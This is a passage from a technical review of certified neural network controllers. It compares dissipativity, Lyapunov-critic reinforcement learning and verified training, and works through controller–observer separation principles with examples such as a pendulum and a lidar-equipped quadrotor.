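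Wang, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity*, argue that joint training produces expensive controllers because it checks Lyapunov conditions at separate states and never adds up the cost along a trajectory. Their alternative uses a generalization of Lyapunov theory. With one state variable and one input, they look for a function V and coefficients q, s and r, with r positive, such that for every action u

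V̇ ≤ w, where w = qx² + 2sxu + ru².

The coefficients may vary with the state. The controller u = −(s/r)x minimizes w, giving w = −δx² with δ = s²/r − q. If δ is positive, V decreases and is a Lyapunov function for that controller.

The same controller also minimizes a certain cost. Completing the square gives w + δx² = r(u + sx/r)². If cost accrues at the rate (w − V̇) + δx², any controller that brings the state to zero has a total cost of V(x₀) plus the integral of r(u + sx/r)². That integral is zero only when u = −(s/r)x, so this controller achieves the minimum, V(x₀).

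This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because training chooses the cost function as well as the controller. For ẋ = x + u, the controller u = −10x is optimal for the cost 80x² + u². If the engineer wants to minimize x² + u² instead, the same controller has a total cost of 5.61x₀² from initial state x₀, more than twice the optimum of 2.41x₀². Wang and colleagues therefore add a cost-shaping term to the loss, which pulls the learned cost function towards the one the engineer wants.

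One study compared four ways of training controllers for a linear circuit, an inverted pendulum and a cart carrying a flexible rod. It measured performance as the squared state plus the squared control, summed along each trajectory and averaged over 30 random starts, where lower is better. The unconstrained method trained the controller to reduce this sum along simulated trajectories, with no stability condition. A constraint solver verified the controllers from the other three methods.

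| Method | Circuit | Pendulum | Pendulum, controller with memory | Flexible rod | Stability proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training with a Lyapunov function | – | 119.7 | 125.7 | 3,191 | Yes |
| Dissipativity, no cost shaping | 34.4 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 413 | Yes |
| Dissipativity with cost shaping | 19.5 | 37.8 | 15.1 | 361 | Yes |
| Unconstrained | 15.0 | 38.8 | 13.7 | 284 | No |

LQR gives the best possible result for the circuit because it minimizes this cost on a linear system. It scored 19.5, the same as the cost-shaped controller, so that controller lost no performance by having a stability proof. The unconstrained controller scored 15.0 but does not stabilize the circuit. Its score is lower only because the cost was summed over a finite time, and it couldn't have beaten LQR over an unlimited run from the same starts.

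On the other systems, the jointly trained controllers had 3 to 11 times the control cost of the unconstrained ones. The cost-shaped controllers also have proofs, but their costs ranged from 3 percent below to 27 percent above those of the unconstrained controllers, so the need for a proof can't explain most of the extra cost of joint training. A more likely cause is that the joint training loss contained the Lyapunov conditions but no cost term. Wang and colleagues did not try adding one, so their results don't show whether an engineer needs dissipativity to bring the cost close to that of an unconstrained controller.

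The 27 percent performance gap on the flexible rod could arise because the controller has to be stable, because its stability has to be provable, or because the certified training did not find the best controller it could certify. The first step in distinguishing these explanations would be to check whether the unconstrained controller stabilizes the rod.

### A quarter of the reward on a flexible rod

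Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, also used a flexible rod on a cart, with controllers that received only the position of the rod's tip. They required the loop to remain stable even if the motor's real force was anywhere between 0.7 and 1.43 times the commanded force, and under certain timing errors. Aviation regulators set requirements of this kind.

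The training alternates between a reinforcement learning update that raises the reward and a convex program that searches for a quadratic certificate for the updated controller. If the program finds none, a second program replaces the controller with a nearby one that can be certified. The certificate applies to a simplified model in which the rod can't bend, while training uses the flexible model.

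Over three runs of each method, rewards averaged about 3,000 for two unconstrained networks, 2,250 for the certified network and 1,500 for a linear controller with the same certified margin. The certified network's reward was therefore a quarter lower than that of the unconstrained networks, a shortfall half as large as the linear controller's. Junnarkar and colleagues call this a typical tradeoff between performance and robustness.

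The reward function complicates that reading. Each run lasts 2,000 steps, and each step earns exp(−‖x‖²) + exp(−u²). A controller that never acts earns the full second term at every step, so it scores at least 2,000, more than the certified linear controller, even though it lets the cart drift. Because this reward favors inaction so heavily, stabilizing the cart loses a lot of reward, and the loss here also includes the effect of making the controller robust to motor errors.

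The unconstrained networks might have had the required margin. One of them had the same structure as the certified network, so the convex program could have searched for a certificate with that network's weights fixed. Finding one would have meant that the certified network lost reward because of how it was trained, not because the proof required it. Junnarkar and colleagues don't report such a test. They also halved the learning rate for the certified network to keep its training steady, which may have affected its score.

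*React to Surprises* (2025) builds stability into the form of the policy to reduce this kind of loss. The loop is then stable for any weights, so ordinary reinforcement learning can adjust them freely. The only remaining loss comes from good policies that don't fit the form, which is meant to be broad enough to exclude few of them.

### When the provable controller is also the cheapest

Engineers have long preferred linear controllers partly because their stability is easy to prove. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) calculates how much performance this preference can sacrifice when the control input is limited. The system is x′ = 1.5x + u with |u| at most 1, the starting state is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the cost is the sum of x².

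The limit on u at x = 1 means that a linear controller u = −kx can't have k above 1, so the first step can at best halve the state. The expected x² after one step is therefore at least 1/12. Giving the linear controller a memory doesn't help, because its first action is still a linear function of the state plus a constant. A network with two ReLU units can compute −1.5x and cut it off at ±1. This brings the state to zero in one step if |x| is at most 2/3, and in two steps otherwise. The expected x² after one step is 1/36. Including the unavoidable cost of the starting state, the total is 0.361, compared with at least 0.417 for any linear controller.

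This result shows a difference between neural and linear controllers, not between certified and uncertified ones. The network is easy to certify, since V = x² decreases under it from every nonzero state between −2 and 2. No controller of any kind achieves a lower control cost, because the network always brings the next state as close to zero as the motor allows. Both performance losses are therefore zero here, while using a linear controller raises the control cost by at least 15 percent without making stability any easier to prove.

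The certificate has to be regional because beyond ±2 the motor is too weak and the state diverges. A test that only accepts global proofs would therefore reject the best controller. Calafiore and El Ghaoui's general tests are global, and they note that such tests can be too conservative for unstable systems with limited motors. In a second example, with two state variables, they capped an LQR controller's output at the motor's limit and estimated its cost at 1.36 from 200,000 random starts. The best linear controller they found had a cost of 3.35. They present this as a simulation result, without a certificate.

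A proof can also understate how well a controller performs. For x′ = 1.2x + u, Calafiore and El Ghaoui certify that a small network's cost is at most 1.30x², while its exact cost is 1.07x². The bound is 21 percent too high because the test allows for any activation function whose output stays within a certain range, not only the one in the network. An engineer who needed a guaranteed cost below 1.2x² would have to reject this controller even though it meets the requirement.

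### Lyapunov terms as guidance for learning

In reinforcement learning, several groups add a Lyapunov function to help the policy learn, and report that the reward goes up. Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, train a network V on recorded transitions so that it is positive and falls along them. They then change the advantage, the number that tells the learning algorithm PPO how much better an action was than expected. With weights 1 − β and β, they combine the usual advantage with

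min(0, −V̇).

The method penalizes only actions that make V rise. On two simulated walking robots rewarded for moving forward, V encouraged the joints to stay near an upright posture. Over five runs, the method typically learned faster than plain PPO and about as fast as SAC, and all the methods reached high rewards.

This version needs fresh data after every change to the policy. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (Gill and Constantiescu, 2025) makes V depend on the action as well as the state, so that V can also be trained on data from older policies. On the pendulum with a weak motor, SAC with this V reached the highest reward of the five methods compared, in the fewest steps, over ten runs. V still rose at a few states along the simulated trajectories, so it isn't a valid certificate.

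*MSACL* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison. Its method also extends SAC, but it trains V on sequences of up to 20 steps and rewards the policy when V falls faster than 15 percent per step. The table gives each method's average reward from 100 starting states, using the best of five training runs. The last column is Chang and Gao's method.

| Task | SAC | MSACL | PPO | PPO with a Lyapunov critic |
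|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 32.3 | 33.2 | 27.1 | 32.3 |
| Pendulum | −544 | 35 | −6,443 | −2,577 |
| Ducted fan | −13 | 89 | −9 | 82 |
| Two-link arm | −160 | 89 | −677 | −172 |
| Car following a path | 10 | 85 | 10 | 40 |
| Quadrotor following a path | −17,264 | 839 | −12,837 | −17,528 |

MSACL earned the highest reward on every task. On the two-link arm, it came within 0.01 of the target from all 100 starts, while SAC did so from 67. But the reward includes a bonus for being that close to the target, so it already favours stable policies. MSACL might not have the same advantage if the reward were for speed or low energy.

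It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from V. MSACL draws whole sequences from its stored data, while SAC draws single steps, so each MSACL update uses more data. Zhang and colleagues found that short sequences did much worse. On the two-link arm, the reward was −209 with a length of 1 and 90 with a length of 20. As the formulas are written, though, a length of 1 also removes the Lyapunov decrease terms. A run with long sequences and no V would separate the two effects, but they don't report one.

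Comparing with PPO better isolates the effect of V, because Chang and Gao's method adds little else to PPO. The addition raised the reward on five of the six tasks and lowered it on the quadrotor. A Lyapunov term can also hurt performance. On the car task, LAC, an older method that builds V from a cost, reached the target from 17 percent of the starts, compared with 85 percent for SAC.

These results fit both the view that a stability requirement lowers performance and the view that it guides learning, but the two apply at different stages of training. A constraint can't improve on the best unconstrained policy, so the large gains on the pendulum and the arm show that SAC and PPO were far from their best. On those tasks, a Lyapunov term that points towards the target helps training find a better policy. On the Van der Pol oscillator, all five methods reached the target from every start, and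 their average costs, excluding the bonus, were between 30.8 and 31.1. When ordinary training works that well, a Lyapunov term can improve little, and a strict constraint can only leave the cost unchanged or raise it.

None of these policies has a formal proof, and Zhang and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee stability. The actor networks in their comparison have two hidden layers of 256 units, whereas the planar quadrotor controller that Yang and colleagues certified has two layers of eight. An engineer who wanted a proof might have to shrink the network, limit its slopes or retrain it on verified bounds, and nobody has measured how much of the extra reward would remain.

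## Why a controller and a state estimator cannot simply be certified separately

Nearly every controller so far has used the full state of its system, which is called state feedback. Most machines measure only part of the state. For example, a cart's sensor may measure position but not velocity. Control that uses only the sensor readings y is called output feedback.

The usual way to estimate the state from sensor readings is with an observer, a program that keeps a running estimate x̂. It simulates the system's equations under the same actions the real system receives, and corrects the simulation whenever the predicted readings differ from the actual ones. The controller then acts on the estimate, u = π(x̂).

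A certificate for u = π(x) doesn't cover this loop, because the loop's state now includes the estimate. Certifying the two parts separately would mean using one function V to prove that the controller works when it knows the exact state, and another function W to prove that the estimation error shrinks to zero. These two proofs are enough for linear systems, but for nonlinear systems both can be correct while the combined loop diverges. A single proof for the whole loop can take far more computation. If a verifier had to cut each axis into ten pieces, one proof with all twelve variables would take a trillion boxes, compared with 2 million for two proofs with six variables each.

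### Why it works for linear systems

Take a linear system in continuous time, dx/dt = Ax + Bu, with readings y = Cx. The standard observer is

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂),

where the matrix L sets how strongly the observer corrects itself. Let the controller be u = −Kx̂, and let e = x − x̂ be the estimation error. When we subtract the observer's equation from the system's, the term Bu cancels, which leaves

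dx/dt = (A − BK)x + BKe,
de/dt = (A − LC)e.

The observer's error affects the state, but the state doesn't appear in the error's equation. The matrix of the combined system is therefore block-triangular, with A − BK and A − LC on the diagonal and a block of zeros below. Its characteristic polynomial is the product of those of the two diagonal blocks, so its eigenvalues are those of A − BK together with those of A − LC. A linear system in continuous time converges exactly when all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, so the combined loop converges if and only if the controller stabilizes the system when given the exact state and the observer's error converges to zero. This is the separation principle, and *Distributed Observer and Controller Design for Linear Systems* (2025) states it in this form.

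The two certificates also combine into one. Suppose V and W are quadratic. Along trajectories, V changes at a rate of at most −a‖x‖² + 2b‖x‖‖e‖, where the second term comes from the estimation error, and W changes at a rate of at most −d‖e‖². Then V + cW decreases everywhere except at the target if acd > b², which holds for any large enough c. Such a c exists because the cross term ‖x‖‖e‖ is of the same order as ‖x‖² and ‖e‖².

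### A nonlinear failure

Consider a system with two state variables,

dx/dt = −x + x²(θ + u), dθ/dt = −kθ,

where k is positive and a sensor measures x but not θ. With full knowledge of the state, the controller u = −θ cancels the nonlinear term and leaves dx/dt = −x. Both variables then decay exponentially from every starting point, and x² + θ² certifies it.

For the observer, let the estimate θ̂ obey the same equation as θ, so dθ̂/dt = −kθ̂. The error e = θ − θ̂ then satisfies de/dt = −ke. It shrinks exponentially whatever x does, and e² certifies that. Now put the two together, with u = −θ̂:

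dx/dt = −x + ex².

To solve this, let z = 1/x. Then dz/dt = z − e, and

z(t) = eᵗ[1/x(0) − e(0)(1 − e^(−(k+1)t))/(k + 1)],

where the e raised to a power is the usual constant 2.718…. As t grows, the subtracted term rises towards e(0)/(k + 1). If x(0)e(0) is greater than k + 1, z reaches zero at some finite time, and x becomes infinite there.

With k = 1, x(0) = 3 and e(0) = 1, x is 5.7 at t = 0.25 and 35 at t = 0.5, and it becomes infinite at about t = 0.55. By then the error has fallen only to 58 percent of its initial value. With e(0) = 0.6 instead, x rises from 3 to 5 and then falls to zero. A larger k enlarges the set of starting points from which x stays finite, but for any k, x still becomes infinite from some starting points.

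The combined certificate x² + ce² fails because of the cross term 2x³e in its rate of change, −2x² + 2x³e − 2kce². For any c and any positive e, this term outweighs the other two once x is large enough. No other function could certify every starting point either, because some trajectories diverge.

The estimate in this example ignores the measured x after the start, so one might blame the observer. But its certificate is as good as that of another observer that works:

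dx̂/dt = −x + x²(θ̂ + u) + (x − x̂), dθ̂/dt = −kθ̂ + x²(x − x̂).

This observer also estimates x, although the sensor already measures it, and uses the difference x − x̂ to correct θ̂. The correction is strong when x is large, which is when an error in θ̂ does most harm. With k = 1, the sum of the two squared errors shrinks at the same rate as e² did before. The same controller, u = −θ̂, reduces the first equation to dx̂/dt = −x̂. So x̂ decays to zero by itself, and x differs from x̂ by no more than the estimation error. If x and x̂ both start at 3 and the initial error in θ̂ is 1, x never exceeds 4e⁻ᵗ.

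Both designs have the same controller certificate and the same guaranteed rate at which the estimation error shrinks. An engineer with only these two results could not tell which loop converges from every initial state and which one can grow without bound.

Control theorists have known of such failures for decades. Andrieu and Praly (2009) give another system in which a controller and an observer designed separately send some solutions to infinity in finite time. Mazenc, Praly and Dayawansa (1994) show that no output-feedback controller can stabilize certain systems from every initial state, even though state feedback can and the readings determine the state. The main obstacle is that an unmeasured variable can become infinite in finite time while the readings stay bounded.

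### Keeping the state bounded while the estimate converges

In the failed loop, the estimation error would have vanished if x had stayed finite for long enough. Ebenbauer, Raff and Allgöwer (2005), in *A Simple Separation Result for Control Affine Systems*, find some form of this condition in most separation theorems. They cite a general result for systems in which one part drives another, as the estimation error drives the state here. If each part converges from every starting point by itself, and all solutions of the full system stay bounded, then the full system converges from every starting point.

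One way to keep solutions bounded is to change the controller. Adding a term to get u = −θ̂ − x gives

dx/dt = −x + ex² − x³.

Whenever |x| exceeds |e|, the last term outweighs the error term, so x moves towards zero. The state therefore stays bounded, and since e tends to zero, x does too, even with the original observer. When θ is known exactly, the added term makes little difference near the target. It helps the controller tolerate a wrong estimate, but the state-feedback certificate doesn't measure that tolerance.

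Some controllers already have this tolerance. Ebenbauer and colleagues prove that separate design works if the controller minimizes a cost of the form q(x) + uᵀRu, grows no faster than a polynomial, and has a slope that grows more slowly than the controller. For an optimal controller such as u = −x³ with R = 1, V falls at a rate of at least x⁶, while an estimation error e can raise it by only about 6|x|⁵|e|, so V still falls when x is large. The controller u = −θ in the failed example is not optimal for any such cost, because it applies control even at x = 0, where control has no effect on the system.

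### Fast observers and limited actions

Another approach is to make the estimate converge before the state has time to go far. A high-gain observer does this by correcting itself very strongly. Khalil and Praly (2013), in *High-gain observers in nonlinear feedback control*, illustrate it on the frictionless cart from the section on control Lyapunov functions, with position x₁, velocity x₂ and applied force u. The controller is u = −2x₁ − 2x₂, and the sensor measures only the position. The observer is

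dx̂₁/dt = x̂₂ + (3/ε)(x₁ − x̂₁), dx̂₂/dt = u + (2/ε²)(x₁ − x̂₁),

and its error has eigenvalues −1/ε and −2/ε, so a small ε makes it fast.

Since the system is linear, the loop is stable for every ε. But suppose the cart starts at rest at position 1 while both estimates start at zero. The observer treats the initial position error as motion, and its velocity estimate briefly rises to about 1/(2ε), a spike known as peaking. With ε = 0.01, the estimate reaches about 50 and the controller applies a force of about −100. A faster observer makes the spike taller and shorter but leaves the total push about the same, and this push brings the cart's velocity to about −2 almost at once. If the controller used the exact state, the cart's speed would never exceed 0.65.

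In a nonlinear system, a spike like this can send the state to infinity. The remedy is to limit the action, an idea Khalil and Praly credit to a 1992 paper by Esfandiari and Khalil. A force limit of 4 is more than the controller needs near this starting point when it knows the state. With that limit, the force stays at its maximum for only about 0.05 time units and changes the velocity by about 0.2. As ε shrinks, the force spends less time at the limit, and the cart's motion approaches its motion under state feedback.

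Teel and Praly turned this idea into the first nonlinear separation principle. The engineer picks a closed and bounded set of starting states inside the state-feedback controller's region of attraction. Because the action is limited, the state can't leave a slightly larger set before some time T. The engineer then chooses ε small enough that the estimation error becomes negligible before T. From then on, the controller acts almost as if it knew the state, and the loop converges. The result is called semi-global because the set can be arbitrarily large within the region of attraction, but a larger set may need a faster observer. Atassi and Khalil (1999), in *A separation principle for the stabilization of a class of nonlinear systems*, add that a sufficiently fast observer recovers the trajectories of the state-feedback loop as well as its stability.

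Sensor noise limits how fast the observer can be, because a high-gain observer in effect differentiates the readings. If the noise never exceeds μ, the estimation error eventually stays below a bound of the form c₁ε + c₂μ/ε. The best ε gives a bound of 2√(c₁c₂μ), so cutting the noise by a factor of 100 cuts the bound only by a factor of 10. Peaking also gets worse with more state variables. In *Output Feedback Control for Stabilizable and Incompletely Observable Nonlinear Systems*, Maggiore and Passino derive a bound for their observer that grows as 1/ρⁿ⁻¹, where ρ plays the role of ε and n is the number of state variables. With four variables and ρ = 0.01, this factor is a million. Limiting the action protects the system but doesn't stop the estimate from peaking, so they instead keep the estimate inside a known set.

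These theorems also require that the state can be determined from the measurements. In the failed example, one can compute θ from x and its rate of change, except at x = 0, where θ has no effect on x. Since x = 0 is the target, the standard high-gain results don't apply to that system.

### Separation through contraction

The remaining approach requires contraction, a stronger property than stability. A system is contracting if any two of its trajectories approach each other exponentially, wherever they start, whereas a Lyapunov function compares each trajectory only with the target.

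*Output-Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems using Control Contraction Metrics and Convex Optimization* (Manchester and Slotine, 2014) designs the controller and the observer by solving a separate convex problem for each. It proves that if both problems have solutions, the combined loop converges exponentially. The method is applied to a jet engine compressor with a sensor for pressure but none for flow. The flow enters the equations through a cubic term. The theorem covers systems in which the effect of the action on dx/dt doesn't depend on the state, which excludes the failed example, where that effect is proportional to x².

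To prove that x stays bounded, they first argue that the difference k(x̂) − k(x) stays bounded because the estimate converges and the controller k is smooth. But a smooth controller can become steeper without limit as x grows, and then a small estimation error can cause a large error in the action. For such a controller, the argument already needs x to be bounded.

Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, close this gap by limiting the slopes explicitly. They write the system as dx/dt = F(x, u), with readings y = h(x), controller K and observer dx̂/dt = L(x̂, u, y), and make four assumptions:

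1. With exact knowledge of the state, the loop dx/dt = F(x, K(x)) is contracting at rate c_K.
2. The slope of K never exceeds a constant ℓ_K, and changing the action by one unit changes F by at most ℓ_u, at every state.
3. An observer whose estimate is exactly right moves exactly as the system does: L(x, u, h(x)) = F(x, u).
4. The observer is contracting at rate c_O for all actions and readings.

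The third and fourth assumptions control the estimation error. The true state and the estimate are both solutions of the observer's equation, with the same actions and readings, so they approach each other:

‖x̂(t) − x(t)‖ ≤ ‖x̂(0) − x(0)‖e^(−c_O t).

The other two assumptions control the state. Acting on x̂ instead of x changes dx/dt by at most ℓ_uℓ_K‖x̂ − x‖. The distance D from the target therefore satisfies

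dD/dt ≤ −c_K D + ℓ_uℓ_K‖x̂ − x‖,

which is a stable linear equation with a disturbance that dies away. When c_K and c_O differ, solving it gives

D(t) ≤ D(0)e^(−c_K t) + ℓ_uℓ_K‖x̂(0) − x(0)‖ · (e^(−c_O t) − e^(−c_K t))/(c_K − c_O).

With c_K = 1, c_O = 3, ℓ_uℓ_K = 2 and an initial error of 1, the estimation error adds at most 0.38 to the distance at any time. Gokhale and colleagues measure the error in a norm in which the observer contracts, so the bound still has to allow for peaking. For the cart with ε = 0.01, the product of ℓ_K and the initial error must be at least 100, because the wrong estimate changes the force by that much.

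The failed example violates the second assumption. Changing u by one unit changes dx/dt by x², which is unbounded, so no ℓ_u exists. The controller u = −θ has a slope of magnitude 1 and the state-feedback loop is contracting, so neither causes the failure. With the observer that corrects θ̂ using x − x̂, the design still violates the second assumption, but it meets the other three and converges from every initial state. The four assumptions are therefore sufficient for separate certification but not necessary.

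### What trained networks would have to satisfy

A trained ReLU network always has a bounded slope, so a ReLU controller meets the controller's half of the second assumption, though ℓ_K may be very large. The slope is unbounded for a policy that switches abruptly between actions. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026), a review of methods that reach the target within a set time, warns that separation generally fails for controllers with unbounded slopes, because the initial estimation error can invalidate the state-feedback certificate.

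Training doesn't ensure the other assumptions. A Lyapunov certificate doesn't show that the loop is contracting. A loop that contracts everywhere converges from every starting state, which is often impossible for an unstable system with a weak motor. An observer network trained on recorded trajectories may estimate well on those trajectories but still drift away from a correct estimate or diverge on unusual readings. The engineer can prevent the drift by building the observer from the system's own equations plus a correction that is zero when the readings match the observer's predictions, but must still prove that the estimate won't diverge.

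*Controller Design for Structured State-space Models via Contraction Theory* (Zakwan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) meets conditions of this kind with a learned model of a motor. The model is a linear system with eight state variables between an input map and an output map, and the input map is a network with 32 hidden neurons. Their separation principle requires that, for each map, the ratio of the size of any output change to the size of the input change causing it stay between two fixed positive limits. They suggest computing these limits after training from the sizes of the weight matrices. This gives an upper limit, but the lower limit needs a separate check because the effects of hidden neurons can cancel. The guarantee applies to the learned model. For the motor's original equations, they instead simulated the controller and observer from ten starting speeds.

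Most neural certificates cover only a region, which also makes separate certification circular. Maggiore and Passino's proof that the estimate converges, for example, assumes that the state stays in a bounded set, but the controller can keep it there only if the estimate is good enough. Requiring the state to start far enough inside the region can remove the circularity. Suppose that inside the certified region, where V is below ρ, using the estimate instead of the true state raises the rate of change of V by at most g times the estimation error, and that the error never exceeds Ee^(−ct). The error can then raise V by at most gE/c in total, so every trajectory that starts with V below ρ − gE/c stays in the region and converges as the error decays.

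In the failed example with k = 1, take V = |x| and the region where |x| is below 5. An error e raises the rate of change of |x| by at most 25|e|. If the initial error is at most 0.1, |x| can rise by at most 2.5, so every start with |x| below 2.5 is safe. This proven limit is far below the true limit for that error, which is 20.

To use it, the engineer needs g, E and c as well as the two certificates. A verifier can bound g from the slopes of V, the dynamics and the controller. E depends on how well the engineer knows the starting state, and peaking can make it much larger than the initial error. If ρ − gE/c is negative, the engineer has to find a controller that tolerates more estimation error or a better observer. Otherwise, the engineer has to treat the estimate as extra state variables and certify the whole loop at once, as methods that train a neural observer with the controller do.

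## Training the controller, observer and certificate together

Treating the estimation error as extra state variables removes the need for a separation principle. A single Lyapunov function V then depends on both the state and the error. This doubles the number of variables the verifier must cover, but a joint certificate can prove much more than two separate ones.

In the failed example from the previous section, with k = 1, the state and the error obeyed

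dx/dt = −x + ex², de/dt = −e.

For an initial error of at most 0.1, separate certificates proved convergence only when |x| was below 2.5. Now take

V = s² + e², where s = x/(1 − xe/2).

Substituting the two equations gives ds/dt = −s, so V falls wherever xe is below 2, and a trajectory that starts in this region stays in it. Both s and e shrink exponentially, so x also tends to zero. For the same initial error, this proves convergence from any |x| below 20, which is the true limit. Because this V depends on the product of x and e, it accounts for how the tolerable error varies with the state, from 0.67 at x = 3 to 0.2 at x = 10.

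### An observer built on the system's equations

Few systems allow such a neat formula, so Yang and colleagues search for one by training. Besides the controller and V, they train a neural observer, which updates its estimate x̂ by

x̂′ = f(x̂, u) + φ(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0).

Here h gives the sensor reading expected in each state, y is the actual reading, and φ is a network. The two φ terms replace the usual linear correction with a learned one. They cancel when the actual reading matches the expected one, so a correct estimate stays correct whatever the weights of φ.

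The controller receives both the estimate and the latest reading, u = π(x̂, y). For a linear system, the estimate is enough for optimal control. In a nonlinear system, two states can have the same estimate, and the reading may distinguish them. The reading is also newer than the estimate, because the observer uses y only to compute the next estimate. Otherwise the controller has the same form as in state feedback.

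With the error now measured as e = x̂ − x, the closed loop is

x′ = f(x, u),
e′ = f(x + e, u) − f(x, u) + φ(x + e, h(x) − h(x + e)) − φ(x + e, 0),

where u = π(x + e, h(x)). These equations depend only on x and e, so the earlier theory applies to the pair (x, e), with a correct estimate (e = 0) as part of the target. The training loop and the verifier's condition stay the same, but the box now has sides for the errors as well.

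With an observer, the guarantee covers pairs of a true state and an initial estimate, but the engineer knows only the estimate. To use the proof, the engineer needs a limit on the initial error and has to check that pairing the estimate with any state within that limit gives a point inside the certified region.

Linear theory still helps to start the training. Yang and colleagues choose the states that the region should grow to cover by adding the LQR controller's Lyapunov function for x to a quadratic function of e from the standard linear estimator. The separation principle provides this kind of combined certificate for linear systems. Training can then add terms that mix x and e.

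### Why the observer needs a loss of its own

Yang and colleagues found that training on the Lyapunov conditions alone can easily diverge and leave the observer unstable. They therefore add to the loss the distance between x̂′ and x′, summed over random pairs of states and estimates. The divergence probably occurs because training can lower the Lyapunov loss by pushing pairs with poor estimates out of the region, where that loss no longer constrains the observer.

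This extra term can't replace the Lyapunov conditions. Consider a cart whose sensor measures position but not velocity, with time step τ and a linear correction with gains l₁ and l₂. The errors in position and velocity become

e₁′ = (1 − l₁)e₁ + τe₂, e₂′ = e₂ − l₂e₁.

If the initial errors are random and equally likely to have either sign, l₁ = 1 and l₂ = 0 minimize the average distance after one step. That observer corrects the position at once but never the velocity. Keeping l₁ = 1 but setting l₂ = 0.25/τ makes both eigenvalues 0.5, so both errors decay to zero. But with τ = 0.05, a position error of 0.1 then changes the velocity estimate by 0.5 in a single step, which the extra loss penalizes. The two terms favor different values of l₂, so their relative weight matters.

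### A pendulum and a drone with a lidar

Yang and colleagues proved stability for two systems, the first such proofs for neural controllers that act on sensor readings. In one, the controller receives only a pendulum's angle, and the motor's torque is limited to a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal (mgl). The motor can hold the pendulum still only within 19.5 degrees of upright, but the box extends to 72 degrees on either side. This proof took 94 seconds.

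In the other, a planar quadrotor has to fly at a constant height of one metre. Its horizontal position doesn't matter, so the state has four variables: height, tilt and their rates of change. With the four errors, V has eight variables. The only sensor is a lidar that measures distances to the ground of up to 5 metres, along six rays spread over 27 degrees on either side. When the drone is level at the right height, both outermost rays measure 1.12 metres. If it tilts by 5 degrees, one measures 1.08 and the other 1.18. The observer can therefore work out height and tilt from a single reading, but it has to infer the rates from successive readings. The proof took 8.9 hours, although the controller and the observer have only two hidden layers of eight neurons each.

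Shi and colleagues later trained both systems on verified bounds. The table compares their results with their measurements of the older networks.

| System (variables in V) | Method | Training | Proof | Certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (4) | Yang and colleagues | 7.3 min | 94 s | 6.26 |
| Pendulum (4) | Shi and colleagues | 11.8 min | 5.3 s | 12.23 |
| Quadrotor (8) | Yang and colleagues | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
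| Quadrotor (8) | Shi and colleagues | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The verifier finished in 0.8 hours only when it loaded the boxes from training, and without them it hadn't finished after 12 hours. The new network was therefore not quick to verify without those boxes, though its region was also much larger. Training ended with 20 million boxes, 6 percent of them unproved. The verifier then examined another 2.7 billion, about 2,200 for each unproved box, compared with 120 in the state-feedback case.

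The certified volume grew 164-fold, which in eight dimensions is equivalent to the region becoming about 1.9 times as wide. The older region fills 0.0007 percent of the box of interest, which has a volume of about 0.001. That is as much as a smaller box with 23 percent of the width in every direction would fill. The newer region fills 0.1 percent, equivalent to 43 percent of the width.

A box of the newer size would allow the drone to be 4 centimetres from its target height and tilted by 15 degrees, with errors of 2 centimetres and 8 degrees in the estimates. Because V is quadratic, the real region is an ellipsoid, cut off where it meets the box. It reaches further in some directions than others and excludes the corners, where several variables are large at once. The region is large enough for rejecting small disturbances in steady flight but not for recovering from a tumble. In simulation,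 the controller and observer of Yang and colleagues settled from most of the box, including far outside their certified region, so the proof covers only a small part of the states from which the loop can settle.

The pendulum's volumes should be treated with some caution because the baseline may come from a different run. The box that Yang and colleagues list for the weak motor has a volume of only 2.5, which can't contain a region of 6.26. Shi and colleagues use a box of volume 23, which Yang and colleagues list for a motor four times as strong.

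### Observers certified through matrix inequalities

In *Neural Observer with Lyapunov Stability Guarantee for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2022) derive conditions on an observer network's weights as matrix inequalities, which a convex optimizer can check without dividing the state space into boxes. For linear systems, one such inequality covers both a neural observer and a neural controller that acts on its estimate, but for nonlinear systems the inequalities cover only the observer.

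Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, make this practical for larger networks. They write the system as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + DK, y = Cx,

where the matrices are known and K collects everything else, including nonlinear forces and disturbances. The observer estimates K as well as x. Training first makes a quadratic V fall at sampled errors, then adjusts the weights until the largest eigenvalue of a certain matrix is negative. The condition then covers errors of any size. The matrix grows with the number of neurons, but the verifier never has to split the state space.

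This form excludes the lidar drone, because the distance along a ray is not a linear function of height and tilt. The proof also assumes a limit on how fast K changes. Where K depends on the state, that limit holds only if the state stays bounded, so the engineer still has to show that the controller keeps it bounded. While K keeps changing, the error may not reach zero. If an error obeys dη/dt = −aη + εw and |w| never exceeds M, it ends up within εM/a of zero. Reducing ε tightens this bound but makes the observer more sensitive to sensor noise.

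Matrix inequalities also tend to certify smaller regions, because they replace each activation function with a range that contains it. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) compares them with alpha-beta-CROWN on a pendulum with a disturbance in its motor. For the same controller and the same V, matrix inequalities certified a region with area 0.16 in two seconds, and alpha-beta-CROWN certified one with area 8.2 in nine minutes. Some of the difference in area comes from the pendulum's gravity term and torque limit, which the matrix method also replaces with ranges.

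### Noise, model errors and cameras

The proofs of Yang and colleagues allow for uncertainty only in the initial state and its estimate. They assume the sensor is exact and the observer uses the system's true equations. If the real next state differs from f(x, u) by δ, an estimate that is exact now is off by δ one step later. A proof can then show only that the loop stays close to the target, as with any lasting disturbance.

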